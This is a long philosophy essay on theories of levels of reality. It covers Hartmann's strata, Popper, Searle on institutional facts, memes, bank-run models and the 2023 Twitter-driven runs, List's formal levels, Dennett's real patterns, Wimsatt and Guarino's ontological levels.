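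The reply protects the law of strength, but it makes the law of freedom harder to understand. Hartmann held that everything has sufficient conditions, and that free will is an additional kind of determination rather than a gap in the causal order. If physical causes are already sufficient to move the engineer's hand, it is unclear what her decision adds.

### Categories in the wrong place

Hartmann thought that metaphysicians repeatedly made the mistake of taking a category that worked well in the stratum where they discovered it and applying it to the others without checking that it belonged there.

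The ancient atomists carried categories upwards when they explained the structure of bodies by atoms moving in empty space and then declared that the soul consists of atoms too. This did not help them explain any feeling or idea. Mechanists about life made a less obvious version of the same mistake. They were right that causes operate in organisms, because causality recurs there. In Hartmann's view, their only mistake was to claim that causality explained everything about an organism's development.

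Aristotle and his successors took the category of purpose, which people know from their own actions, and applied it downwards to all of nature, even lifeless things. Hartmann objected that a purpose requires an intelligence that sets it. Anyone who attributes purposes to stones must therefore place an intelligence in the stones or above them, and Hartmann thought this was why such theories always led to God or to pantheism. Aristotle would have rejected the premise, since he held that nature can act for an end without deliberating. But he would then need to explain what an end is when nobody has it in mind.

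Biology was open to both mistakes because nobody understood how organisms develop. Mechanists explained development by causes from the layer below, and vitalists explained it by purposes from the layers above. People can also extend the categories of life to higher or lower layers, as when they treat a human community, or even the cosmos, as an organism.

Hartmann thought it worse to explain a higher layer by a lower one than a lower layer by a higher one. Explaining a falling stone by a purpose is wrong but easy, because a rich category will cover a simple event. Explaining thought by mechanics is hopeless, because mechanics is too limited to account for it. But he credited materialists with seeing that the categories of lower layers recur in higher ones, and not the other way round.

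Hartmann did not forbid all transfers of categories between layers. We have to examine each category separately to find out how far it reaches. This limits his diagnosis, because we can't use it to identify a mistaken transfer until we have done so. Bertalanffy cited Hartmann, whose theory gives us a reason to check the laws of general systems theory in each science separately, but no reason to expect them to fail.

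In the same book, first published in Germany during the Second World War, Hartmann claimed that the unity of a people has its roots in the biological unity of a race. He should have checked this transfer more carefully. He thought some writers exaggerated what racial biology could do for cultural problems, but his claim still fits badly with his own account of language and law, which people learn from those around them, whatever their ancestry.

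### Personal, objective and objectivated spirit

Hartmann divides the spiritual stratum into three parts. *Personal* spirit is an individual's thinking, willing and planning. *Objective* spirit is the living language, law, morality and science of a community. *Objectivated* spirit consists of things people have made, such as books, buildings and works of art. When a loan officer approves a mortgage, her decision belongs to personal spirit, the property law she applies belongs to objective spirit, and the printed contract is objectivated spirit.

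She learned the law from others, may change it slightly through her work, and will pass it on to her successors. The law can outlive her, but only if other people carry it on. Objectivated spirit can outlast all the people who carried it. Etruscan inscriptions, for instance, have survived for some two thousand years since the last speakers of Etruscan died.

No single person has the whole of a language or a legal system in mind. Hartmann disagreed with some idealist philosophers who concluded that a larger consciousness must contain it. He distinguished consciousness from spirit, writing that "Consciousness divides; the spirit unites." He argued that we know of no consciousness except that of individuals, and that nobody can act or suffer on another's behalf.

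According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also denied that will, foresight and purposeful activity pass from individuals to objective spirit. On this view, a bank has rules and traditions, but only its people have plans. His case is weaker here than for consciousness, because a committee can apparently arrive at a plan that none of its members had beforehand, whereas nobody can feel another person's pain. Philosophers who believe in group agents count such plans as the group's own.

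### Are these the right strata?

Hartmann was never sure where the mental stratum ended and the spiritual one began. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he assigned language, consciousness and foresight sometimes to one stratum and sometimes to the other, and said that the same acts of consciousness belong to both. Psychologists now study reasoning and planning along with perception and emotion. If all of these are mental, personal spirit is only the upper part of the mental stratum, and the boundary between the two strata should lie between what individuals think and what communities share.

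Poli (2001), in *The Basic Problem of the Theory of Levels of Reality*, agrees with Hartmann that categories define the strata, but he counts three: material, mental and social. He merges the inanimate and living strata into one because life adds categories to those of chemistry without starting a new series. Molecules, cells and organisms are layers within this material stratum, and they differ in how finely they divide up matter. The mental and social strata each start a new series of categories.

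According to the P2P Foundation's *Integrative Levels of Reality*, Poli also arranges the strata in a triangle instead of a single column. In his account, the mental and the social emerge together from the material stratum, and neither is the other's foundation.

This arrangement makes better use of Hartmann's distinction, since superformation now occurs only within a stratum. It also fits Emmeche and colleagues' suspicion that mind and society partly constitute each other. But it conflicts with the law of indifference, because if each needs the other, the mental stratum can no longer exist without the social one. Hartmann could point out that some minds do not need a culture, since animals and young children are conscious without having laws or a language.

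Schiemann (2019) objects in *Levels of the World* that Hartmann's strata follow everyday experience more closely than science. People meet lifeless objects, living things, feelings and customs in ordinary life, but physicists describe a stranger world at very small and very large scales. According to standard quantum theory, some individual events happen by chance, and distant particles can show correlations unlike anything among ordinary objects. Cosmologists consider whether space and time had a beginning. Hartmann knew about relativity and quantum theory but refused to revise his categories to fit them. He insisted that space itself cannot be curved, that events can be absolutely simultaneous, and that nothing happens without a cause.

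Schiemann therefore proposes separate levels for the very small and the very large. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had already given atomic processes a level of their own in a manuscript from the early 1940s.

The objection most weakens Hartmann's treatment of causality, which he placed in the lowest stratum and said recurs in all the others. If some quantum events have no sufficient cause, then strict causality is at best an approximation that holds for larger things, and it fails in the stratum that was supposed to supply it to the rest. This matters less for his account of life, mind and culture, most of which does not depend on what happens inside atoms. But he overruled the physicists on this point despite having said that philosophers must draw their categories partly from the sciences.

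Schiemann also doubts that each stratum needs all of those below it. His example resembles Kim's android. Researchers in artificial intelligence hope to build machines that match human cognitive abilities without being alive. Hartmann's main evidence that mind depends on life was that nobody had ever found a mind without an organism, so a single clear exception would refute the claim. Skill at cognitive tasks would not be enough to show that a machine was an exception, however, because Hartmann's mental stratum also includes pleasure and displeasure.

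### Is it a theory of emergence?

The law of novelty resembles Broad's doctrine of emergent properties, but Hartmann refused to present his theory as an account of emergence and left open how the higher strata came into existence. He accepted that life appeared late in the history of the universe and minds later still, but he rejected two explanations of this. The first is that matter "produced" life, which he argued would require matter to contain life's categories already. The second is that life "evolved" in the literal sense of unfolding, which would require life to have been folded up in matter from the start.

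Hartmann offered a third possibility, but only as a hypothesis. Some physical structures might become unstable, and a few of these, instead of falling apart, might become stable again by regulating themselves. They would then come under the categories of life. This describes the transition but doesn't explain it, because Hartmann does not say where the new categories come from if the physical structures do not give rise to them.

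The ethologist Konrad Lorenz wanted to read the strata as stages of evolution. Poli recounts that Lorenz asked Roberto Corti, who knew Hartmann well, what Hartmann would have thought of this. Corti was certain Hartmann would have rejected it, but added, "And yet this is the only way to do anything with it."

The philosophers Daniel Dahlstrom and Keith Peterson argue that emergentist readings of Hartmann confuse the series of strata with a hierarchy of parts and wholes. This is a good objection for mind and culture, since Hartmann denies that a mind has cells as its parts. It is less convincing for life, because an organism does consist of molecules. Hartmann claims that the organism has its own principles that those of its molecules do not explain, which is very close to what Broad meant by emergence.

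Hartmann also differs from Broad, who held that the parts of a whole and their arrangement fix its properties. Under Hartmann's law of matter, the lower stratum only restricts what the higher one can be. Taken literally, the law would allow two worlds to be physically identical but differ in what the people in them think. The mental stratum would then depend on the physical one for its existence without supervening on it.

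## Are money, laws and stories a layer of their own?

Hartmann put a person's reasoning and her country's laws in the same stratum, but the philosopher Karl Popper separated them. In *Three Worlds* (1978), he argued for "at least three different but interacting sub-universes". World 1 contains physical bodies, World 2 mental states, and World 3 the products of human minds, such as theories, laws and novels. A copy of a novel belongs to World 1 as paper and ink, and a reader's enjoyment of it belongs to World 2. The novel itself, which is the same in every copy, belongs to World 3, along with most of what Hartmann called objective and objectivated spirit.

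### Consequences that nobody has noticed

Popper's best argument for World 3 is that theories have consequences nobody has noticed. People invented the counting numbers but had to discover which of them are prime. Euclid later proved that there is no largest prime. This followed from the rules of counting before anyone had thought of the question, so it was not a fact about anybody's beliefs.

Laws can have unnoticed consequences too. Suppose one section of a tax code lets companies deduct the interest they pay, and a later section counts payments to a company's owner as interest if she has lent it money. An owner can then cut her company's tax by lending it her savings. The legislators may not have intended this, and it may be years before an accountant notices it.

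Popper also held that World 3 objects are real because they can change physical things, though only through people who understand them. In a 1967 lecture he imagined two disasters. In the first, all machines are destroyed along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but libraries and our ability to learn from books survive. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too. Popper thought civilisation might recover from the first after much suffering, but that recovering from the second would take thousands of years.

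The thought experiment shows that books matter. Someone who believes only in bodies and minds can accept that, but has a harder time explaining unnoticed consequences. She could say that a loophole exists if anyone who applied the rules correctly would find it, which makes it a fact about what people would do. But everyone might apply the rules wrongly, so "correctly" can't just mean "as people would apply them". This reply is strong for mathematics, where a theorem follows from the axioms even if every mathematician denies it, but weaker for law, where courts help to settle what a statute means. If every court rejects the accountant's reading, it is doubtful that the loophole ever existed.

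### Searle's formula

The philosopher John Searle tried to explain institutions without a third world. His book *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) distinguishes brute facts, which don't depend on human institutions, from institutional facts, which hold only because people collectively accept them. In a debate about the book, also titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith and Searle (2003) give the existence of the Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one.

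Searle's formula for creating institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". In the simplest case, X is a physical object or event and Y is a status that carries rights or duties. A piece of paper (X) counts as a five-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). A high wall keeps people out physically, but a row of stones can also keep them out if everyone accepts it as a border. The formula can apply to its own results. For example, certain sounds count as a promise, and a promise of the right kind counts as a contract.

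An institutional fact about an object can differ from what anyone believes about that object. A genuine banknote that slips behind a cabinet at the mint is still money even if nobody ever sees it, and a perfect forgery is not money even if every shopkeeper accepts it. People accept a general rule about which notes are money, and the rule covers notes they have never thought about. This is a modest version of Popper's point about unnoticed consequences, but explaining it requires only minds, physical objects and a shared rule.

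### Money with no physical X

The ontologist Barry Smith objected that the formula works for dollar bills and presidents but fails for debts, prices and the money in a bank's computers. He calls these "free-standing Y terms", meaning statuses that no physical thing has.

Magnetic traces on a disk are only a record of electronic money, although Searle had suggested that the money could consist of them. If a bank copies its ledger to a second server, its customers do not become twice as rich. Smith (2008), in *Searle and de Soto*, makes the same distinction about chess. Players can write down their moves, but the written record isn't part of the game. Two strong players can play without a board by calling out their moves.

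Searle conceded that no concrete object has the status of electronic money. He still thought that Smith had misunderstood him, because he had set out to explain facts and the powers they give people, not to analyse "social objects" (Smith and Searle). If a customer has $500 in her account, she can pay a bill of $500 and the bank owes her that sum. This requires people who have these rights and duties and others who recognise them, but it doesn't require an object that is the $500. In a later book, Searle treated his formula as a special case of a more general process, in which people create a status by representing it as existing. A legislature can create a company this way without turning any existing thing into one.

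This is a good reply, but it changes how the cultural layer depends on the layers below. A banknote is made from a single piece of paper, whereas a bank balance depends on a scattered collection of records, habits, laws and expectations. The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris thinks that records matter more than Searle allows, and that the rules behind social objects depend on recordings and documents. If a fire destroyed one bank's servers, its customers would still own their deposits, and a court could use their statements to work out how much. If every record and memory of a deposit disappeared, it is hard to see what would make it true that the bank still owed the money, which suggests that money can depend on records without being identical to them.

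Smit, Buekens and du Plessis argue in *What is Money?* that we can understand institutional objects completely in terms of actions and incentives, without giving them any special status. People accept money because they expect others to accept it from them later. This explains very well why money circulates, but it explains less well why a forgery that circulates just as easily isn't money, unless we add the incentives of the police and the courts.

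### Are ideas copied?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture evolves much as living things do. He called a unit of culture that passes between people, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches, a "meme". Memes vary, and people copy some more often than others. A meme can therefore become common because it is good at spreading, whether or not it benefits the people who hold it. One example is a chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain.

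The anthropologist Dan Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) challenges the assumption that people copy ideas. One version of an idea may lead to another very similar version without the second inheriting its features from the first. When people start laughing because a friend does, her laugh triggers something they already know how to do, so they are not copying it. Similarly, someone who tries to reproduce a badly drawn five-pointed star will probably draw a better one, because she recognises a star and draws it from her own knowledge.

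The same thing happens with stories. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, English students read a Native American tale and retold it from memory. They dropped the parts that made no sense to them and turned canoes into boats. If each teller passed on 90% of the details and nobody restored any, only about 12% would be left after twenty retellings. Traditional tales last much longer than that. Sperber's explanation is that listeners rebuild a story from fragments, and they arrive at similar versions because they have similar minds and background knowledge. He calls the forms that people tend to arrive at "attractors". On this view, memeticists need to explain why culture is stable, but they instead treat its stability as evidence of accurate copying.

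Much of the claim that stories evolve survives this objection. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, treat culture as a population of items whose frequencies change over time, and count this as evolution. They think natural selection describes it only in some circumstances, and that replication is a narrower case still. Chain letters, statutes and religious texts come closest to replication, because people copy them word for word. People retelling a rumour about a bank can easily turn "the bank has lost money on its bonds" into "the bank is bust", and such changes may matter as much as how often they pass the rumour on.

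Dawkins's observation about harmful ideas also holds, since an idea that people rebuild can still spread while harming them. Spreading this way doesn't make a story, or even a whole ideology, an agent with goals.

### A bank run with 100 depositors

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of how the belief that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. In a simplified version, a bank has 100 depositors with 1 unit each. It keeps 20 units in cash and has lent out the other 80. Borrowers will eventually repay in full, but anyone who buys the loans today will pay only half price. The bank can therefore raise at most 20 + 40 = 60 units today, although it owes 100.

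The bank pays people in the order they arrive. Once it runs out of cash, it has to sell 2 units of loans for each further unit it pays out, which leaves less for those who wait.

| Withdrawals today | Loans sold | Loans left | Each person who waits eventually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 60 | 20 | 0.40 |
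| 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

If a depositor expects nobody else to withdraw, she will get her 1 unit back either way, so she might as well skip the trip to the bank. If everyone reasons like this, nobody runs and everyone gets paid. If she expects everyone else to run, she gets nothing by waiting, but joining the queue at a random place gives her a 60% chance of getting her whole unit back. If everyone reasons like this, the bank fails and 40 people lose everything. Each expectation therefore comes true if all the depositors act on it.

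The bank has the same cash, loans and borrowers in both cases, so the story that depositors believe determines the outcome. A depositor doesn't have to believe a rumour to act on it. If she knows that the bank is sound but expects more than 20 others to withdraw, she should still run. The outcome depends on what depositors expect of one another, and a public story can change everyone's expectations at once. A law under which the government guarantees every deposit removes the second outcome, because nobody then gains by running.

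But stories can do this only if the bank's finances make both outcomes possible. If the loans were worth only 60, the bank would have 80 units to cover deposits of 100. Even if everyone else waited, a depositor could get 1 unit by withdrawing today but only about 0.8 by waiting. Withdrawing would then be the best choice whatever the others did, and a reassuring story could not save the bank unless people misjudged its finances.

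History suggests that whether a bank fails usually depends more on its finances than on the story told about it. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Both strong and weak banks suffered runs, and most runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after one.

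The closest match to the model is a set of 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of these banks failed, and Correia and colleagues found that those that failed were weak or fraudulent. Sound banks borrowed from other banks, got more money from their owners, or temporarily stopped paying out, and the model leaves out these options. The sample is small, but the result makes it doubtful that false rumours alone have often destroyed healthy banks.

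### Economic stories as epidemics

The economist Robert Shiller thinks that stories also help to cause booms and recessions. In *Narrative Economics*, a 2017 lecture that he expanded into a book in 2019, he borrowed a model of infectious disease to describe how they spread. Let S be the share of people who haven't heard a story, I the share who are telling it, and R the share who have lost interest. Then:

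- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

Here c measures how contagious the story is and r how quickly its tellers lose interest. Suppose that, while the story is new, each teller recruits one person every two weeks and loses interest after four weeks on average. Each early teller then recruits two more, and the story spreads. The share of people telling it peaks at about 15%, when half the population has heard it, and the story dies out after reaching about 80%. Tellers run out of new listeners, so the story fades even if nobody refutes it.

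Shiller counted how often certain phrases appeared in digitised books and newspapers. One was "Laffer curve", the name of a graph showing that cutting tax rates can raise revenue if rates are high enough. The economist Arthur Laffer is supposed to have drawn it on a restaurant napkin in 1974. Mentions took off a few years later and eventually declined, roughly as the model predicts.

Many fashions rise and fall in this way, however, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence for the model and no evidence that the story changed the economy. People may tell gloomy stories because business is already bad, and Shiller acknowledges that causes can run in both directions. The model also treats a story as one thing that people either have or don't have. Sperber disputes this, although an epidemic model can include mutation.

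### Twitter and the bank runs of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, failed on 10 March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. On Twitter, depositors discussed withdrawing their money. Other regional banks soon came under pressure.

Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested whether Twitter made bank runs worse. Tweets sent during a run may be reactions to it, so they counted tweets that mentioned each bank's stock symbol between 1 January and 15 February, before the trouble started. They divided the banks into three groups by number of tweets and compared how far their shares fell from 1 to 14 March. In the June 2023 draft, shares in the most-discussed third of banks lost 6.6 percentage points more than those in the least-discussed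 third. In the August 2025 revision, the extra loss for banks with high exposure to Twitter was 4.3 points.

Twitter mattered most for banks that were already vulnerable. The 2023 draft measured vulnerability by uninsured deposits and by losses on assets as interest rates rose. Among banks with a lot of both, those that people had been tweeting about also lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023.

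It is less clear that any particular story was responsible. In the first draft, negative tweets had an immediate effect on share prices. But the revised version reports that attention amplified the risk of a run, especially when people shared tweets widely, and that negative sentiment did not. A thread from 18 January accurately described many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but attracted little notice until March, when people rediscovered it and shared it more than 1,000 times. This fits the calculation above, in which depositors need to know what others are likely to do. When they see a widely shared tweet, they know that others have seen the news too.

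The study's main weakness is that it infers runs mostly from share prices. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% were among them. A few very large depositors drove the runs and ordinary customers hardly took part, so it is misleading to picture a frightened crowd on social media. But Cipriani and colleagues also found that many banks with equally bad finances escaped, and that depositors were much more likely to run on banks with publicly traded shares. They take this as evidence that public signals help depositors to coordinate.

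Banks that people tweet about may also differ in other ways, so *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) examines what happened after Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017. Tweets about banks that had previously received little attention rose by nearly 38% relative to tweets about other banks. The less stable deposits at the banks that had received little attention then became more than twice as sensitive to poor profits. This is better evidence of a causal effect because the change to Twitter had nothing to do with any bank's finances, though the study covers only banks owned by listed companies.

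Bank runs are still hard to predict from what people say online. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) analyses 160,000 tweets and finds that sentiment worsened before the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, but that such signals produce too many false alarms to work as a warning system on their own.

### A stratum or a pattern?

Someone who believes culture is a separate stratum can apply Hartmann's test by looking for categories that the lower strata lack. For example, a contract can be void and a theory can contradict itself, but it makes no sense to call a brain or a crowd void. Contracts and theories also have consequences that nobody has thought of.

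On the opposing view, cultural constructs are patterns in what people think, expect and do, along with the records they keep. A "void" contract is one that courts will not enforce, and a story is a set of similar versions in different people's heads. Once we have described all the versions, expectations and incentives, there is nothing left for a further layer to contain.

The second view is more convincing for the rumour in a bank run. The rumour affects depositors only through their beliefs about the bank and one another, and those beliefs are enough to explain the run. The first view is stronger for mathematics, because everyone can be wrong about what follows from a set of axioms. Laws and money fall in between. They apply to cases nobody has considered, but they would stop existing if people permanently stopped accepting them and kept no record of them.

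Even if some cultural constructs form a layer of their own, it would not sit neatly on top of society, because a social organisation such as a bank depends on law for its licence, its deposits and its officers' powers.

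## Are the layers in the world or only in our descriptions?

Someone who thinks culture is only a pattern in what people think and do could say something similar about life, minds and societies. To judge that claim, we need a definition of "level" that doesn't assume an answer. The philosopher Christian List gives one in *Levels: Descriptive, Explanatory, and Ontological* (2019). His definition applies to ways of describing the world as well as to layers of the world itself.

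### List's definition

A system of levels, in List's sense, consists of a class of levels and a class of mappings between them. A mapping from level A to level B takes each way things could be at A to the way things must then be at B. If there is such a mapping, B supervenes on A, so the facts at A settle the facts at B. The mappings must meet three conditions:

- *Composition*: if there is a mapping from A to B and another from B to C, there is also a mapping from A to C, which is the result of applying one after the other.
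- *Identity*: every level has a mapping to itself that changes nothing.
- *Uniqueness*: there is at most one mapping from any given level to any other.

Composition means that if physics determines chemistry and chemistry determines biology, then physics determines biology. Identity means that each level trivially supervenes on itself. Uniqueness means that the lower-level facts determine the higher-level ones in just one way. List follows Jaegwon Kim in calling B "higher" than A if B supervenes on A but not vice versa.

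*Levels of grain* are one of several kinds of system that fit this definition. We sort a single set of possibilities into groups, ignoring the differences within each group. Each way of sorting is a level, and coarser sortings are higher levels. List thinks it most natural to read these levels as ways of representing the world, since they correspond to the distinctions that someone can draw.

Each *ontological level* has its own set of possible worlds. A world at the physical level settles every physical fact, while a world at the psychological level settles every psychological fact but leaves many physical details open. Each lower-level world determines one higher-level world, and every higher-level world has at least one lower-level world that realises it. In multiple realisation, several lower-level worlds determine the same higher-level world, so the mapping is many-to-one.

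In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) correct one detail of List's account by allowing mappings that leave out some lower-level worlds. The chemistry of Venus's atmosphere, for example, presumably determines no biological facts of any interest, because nothing there is alive.

### The levels of a die

A rolled die shows how levels of grain work. The finest level distinguishes all six faces. A coarser one records only whether the number is odd or even, and another only whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6).

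| Face | Odd or even | Low or high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd | Low |
| 2 | Even | Low |
| 3 | Odd | Low |
| 4 | Even | High |
| 5 | Odd | High |
| 6 | Even | High |

Anyone who knows the face can work out the other two columns, so both supervene on the faces. But neither supervenes on the other. Rolls of 1 and 5 are both odd, though one is low and the other high. Rolls of 1 and 2 are both low, though one is odd and the other even. Odd/even is therefore neither higher nor lower than low/high, so no single ladder can contain both.

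We can also combine the two branches by recording both whether each roll is odd or even and whether it is low or high. This gives the four groups {1, 3}, {5}, {2} and {4, 6}, a level finer than odd/even or low/high but coarser than the six faces.

There are 203 ways to sort six faces into groups, and each is a possible level of grain. One of them puts 1, 4 and 6 in one group and 2, 3 and 5 in the other. Under the definition, this sorting counts as a level just as odd and even does, so a realist about levels needs a further test to pick out the ones that matter.

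The die can also show how ontological levels differ from levels of grain. Suppose a casino pays out on odd numbers, and this rule holds in every possibility we consider. "Win or lose" then sorts the rolls the same way as "odd or even". Because there is only one sorting, they are a single level of grain. They can still be two ontological levels, each supervening on the other, because List does not require a higher-level fact to *be* a group of lower-level possibilities. Anyone who counts two levels here has to explain why winning is more than another name for rolling an odd number.

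### What happens to the order from matter to narratives?

List's own example of levels that form no ladder is biology and geology. Both presumably supervene on physics, but neither supervenes on the other.

The five layers have the same problem. If Kim's android is possible, mental facts do not supervene on biological ones. If an automatic press had never printed the unseen banknote behind the cabinet at the mint, everybody could still have had exactly the same thoughts, but there would be one fewer genuine note. Facts about money therefore don't supervene on facts about minds, although they may supervene on minds and matter together.

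All five layers may still depend on matter, but it is no longer true that each supervenes on the one directly below it. The order looks more like a branching tree than a ladder. List's definition doesn't require a lowest level, since every level could supervene on a lower one.

In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) considers the view that a complete third-person description of the world would leave open what anyone's experience is like. If so, a description that includes a first-person point of view contains more information, and the third-person facts follow from it. In List's terms, the first-person level is then *lower* than the third-person level of ordinary science, whereas consciousness is usually placed higher. Physicalists would reject the premise, since they think that the physical facts settle the facts about experience. But the example still shows that "higher"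 in this framework means less detailed, not more complex or later in the history of the universe.

In *The Reality Ouroboros* (Nautilus, 2024), David Krakauer and David Wolpert suggest that the levels form a circle. In one version, mathematics gives rise to physics, physics to neurobiology, neurobiology to minds, and minds to mathematics. They call the choice of starting point arbitrary and hold that no science is more fundamental than any other.

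This can't be a circle of supervenience if there is multiple realisation anywhere on it. The mappings around the circle compose into a single mapping from physics to physics. Uniqueness requires this to be the identity mapping, which returns every physical state to itself. But if two physical states lead to the same thought, the thought doesn't determine which of them to return to.

The circle makes more sense if its arrows stand for different relations. Brains produce minds, and minds devise the mathematics that physicists use to describe matter, but planets don't depend on the equations that describe them. The circle is a reasonable picture of how the sciences use one another's results, but it gives us no reason to think that matter depends on minds. Krakauer and Wolpert organised a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute on whether one level might be the natural starting point after all, because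 the others follow from it with the most predictive power.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that could separate useful groupings from arbitrary ones. By this test, a pattern in some data is real if there is a way to describe the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if nobody has thought of it.

Listing the colours of 1,000 tiles that alternate between black and white takes 1,000 bits, one for each tile, but a short sentence gives the same information. The pattern can have exceptions. If a random 1% of the tiles are the wrong colour, we can state the rule and encode the exceptions in about 81 bits. With 10% wrong, the exceptions take about 470 bits. With 50% wrong, they take 1,000, so the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left. Allowing for exceptions is important in psychology and economics, where almost every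 generalisation has them.

Dennett's best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A certain arrangement of five "on" cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A cell-by-cell record of a glider on a 100 by 100 grid for 200 steps takes two million bits. We can replace it with a sentence that gives the glider's starting place, direction and speed.

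However, the first frame and the rules also generate the whole record, and both can be described using only cells, so we don't need gliders to make the description short. Knowing about gliders mainly saves work. To find the glider's position after 200 steps from the rules alone, a computer has to check 10,000 cells 200 times, while someone who knows about gliders only has to divide 200 by 4. Saving work matters more to people than to a being with unlimited time. But the shortcut works because gliders in the grid move at a constant speed, whether or not anyone observes them.

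Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs and desires, which he saw as patterns that let us predict people without tracking their neurons. He accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, without either observer being wrong.

Too many patterns pass Dennett's test for it to establish a particular set of layers. James McAllister points out that data contain many patterns, and asks how we can tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. For example, withdrawals from a bank may follow a weekly rhythm, a monthly rhythm around payday and a slow trend over several years. Dennett can call all three patterns real, but they are not three layers of reality.

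Tyler Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account involves and proposes a stricter test for whether a pattern is genuine. We have to interpret a physical system before we can say that it has a pattern, and the pattern passes the test only if a short program can compute the interpretation. This would rule out the claim that a passing cloud is playing chess, because matching the cloud's shapes to positions on the board would require a list about as long as the game.

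### Peaks of regularity

Real patterns would form levels if they clustered. William Wimsatt, whose looser account of levels grew out of Herbert Simon's work, argues that they do. *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt 1994) describes a graph of regularity and predictability against the size of objects. If regularities were spread evenly over all sizes, the line would be flat. Wimsatt thinks it has peaks, for instance at the sizes of atoms and molecules, and he identifies levels with these peaks. He says theorists work at levels "because that's where the entities are". Things at a peak interact mostly with one another, so scientists can build simpler theories about them than about slightly larger or smaller things.

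Wimsatt compares this with an artificial scheme in which every doubling creates a new level. Two cells would be one level above a single cell, four cells two levels above, and so on. An embryo follows this scheme for only its first few divisions, and no branch of biology studies things with exactly 1,048,576 cells. The scheme is plainly worse than some others, which it wouldn't be if levels were a matter of convention.

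A level depends on which forces and interactions dominate. Size is usually a good guide to that, but it does not define a level by itself. A dust particle and a bacterium jiggle in water in much the same way because they have similar sizes and masses, but a black hole the size of a bacterium would not.

Wimsatt also has a general test for what is real, which he calls *robustness*. We should trust that something exists if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%. The independence is essential. Biologists once thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which appeared under various treatments. But its size and number changed with how they prepared the cells, and most now believe that the preparation created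 it.

The graph is hard to draw because we must decide which regularities to include and how to count them, questions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Carl Craver. If we count the regularities scientists have found, a peak might partly reflect where they have looked. Wimsatt can answer that robust levels do not depend on any single way of counting. He also has a reason to expect peaks, because complex things form more easily from stable units, as Simon's watchmakers illustrate.

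Even if Wimsatt is right, his argument doesn't support the order from matter to narratives. He says it is a mistake to treat the material, psychological and socio-cultural realms as single levels, and gives Popper's three worlds as an example. The social realm alone includes families, mobs, social classes and nations. The peaks also become less distinct among larger and more complicated things. Wimsatt thinks that much of psychology and social science deals with "causal thickets", where the connections are too dense to divide into levels. His argument is therefore most convincing for atoms and molecules, and least convincing for minds and institutions.

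### The statue and the clay

Another argument for levels starts from the changes a thing can survive. If someone squashes a clay statue, the statue is destroyed but the clay survives. One thing can't both survive an event and be destroyed by it, so the statue and the clay must be two things, even though they were in the same place.

If a restorer replaces the statue's clay bit by bit over a century, the same statue may outlast the original clay. That would answer a critic who might say that the statue was only a phase of the clay, as childhood is a phase of a person's life, because a phase of the clay can't outlast it.

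The computer scientist Nicola Guarino used this kind of argument to organise the categories in language databases. Guarino, in *Some Ontological Principles for Designing Upper Level Lexical Resources*, discusses a vase instead of a statue, and sorts things into levels by the conditions under which they continue to exist. These are some of his levels:

| Level | Example | What it must keep in order to survive |
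|---|---|---|
| Mereological | An amount of clay | The same parts |
| Topological | A single piece of clay | Its connectedness |
| Morphological | A cubic block | Roughly the same shape |
| Functional | An artefact | Its function |
| Biological | A human body | Life |
| Intentional | A person or a robot | The capacity for intentional behaviour |
| Social | A company | The connections among its members |

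Guarino adopts the philosopher E. J. Lowe's principle that nothing can belong to two kinds with different identity conditions. A company is therefore not the same thing as a group of people. The bank in the earlier example supports this, because it survives the departure of every employee, while the group of people who worked there on a particular day does not gain or lose members.

But the argument implies a lot of objects. A cube of clay on a desk would be at least three things: an amount of clay, a piece of clay and a cube. Guarino accepts this "moderate proliferation" as a drawback of his approach. His levels also differ from the usual layers, since the piece and the cube belong to different levels although both are simply matter.

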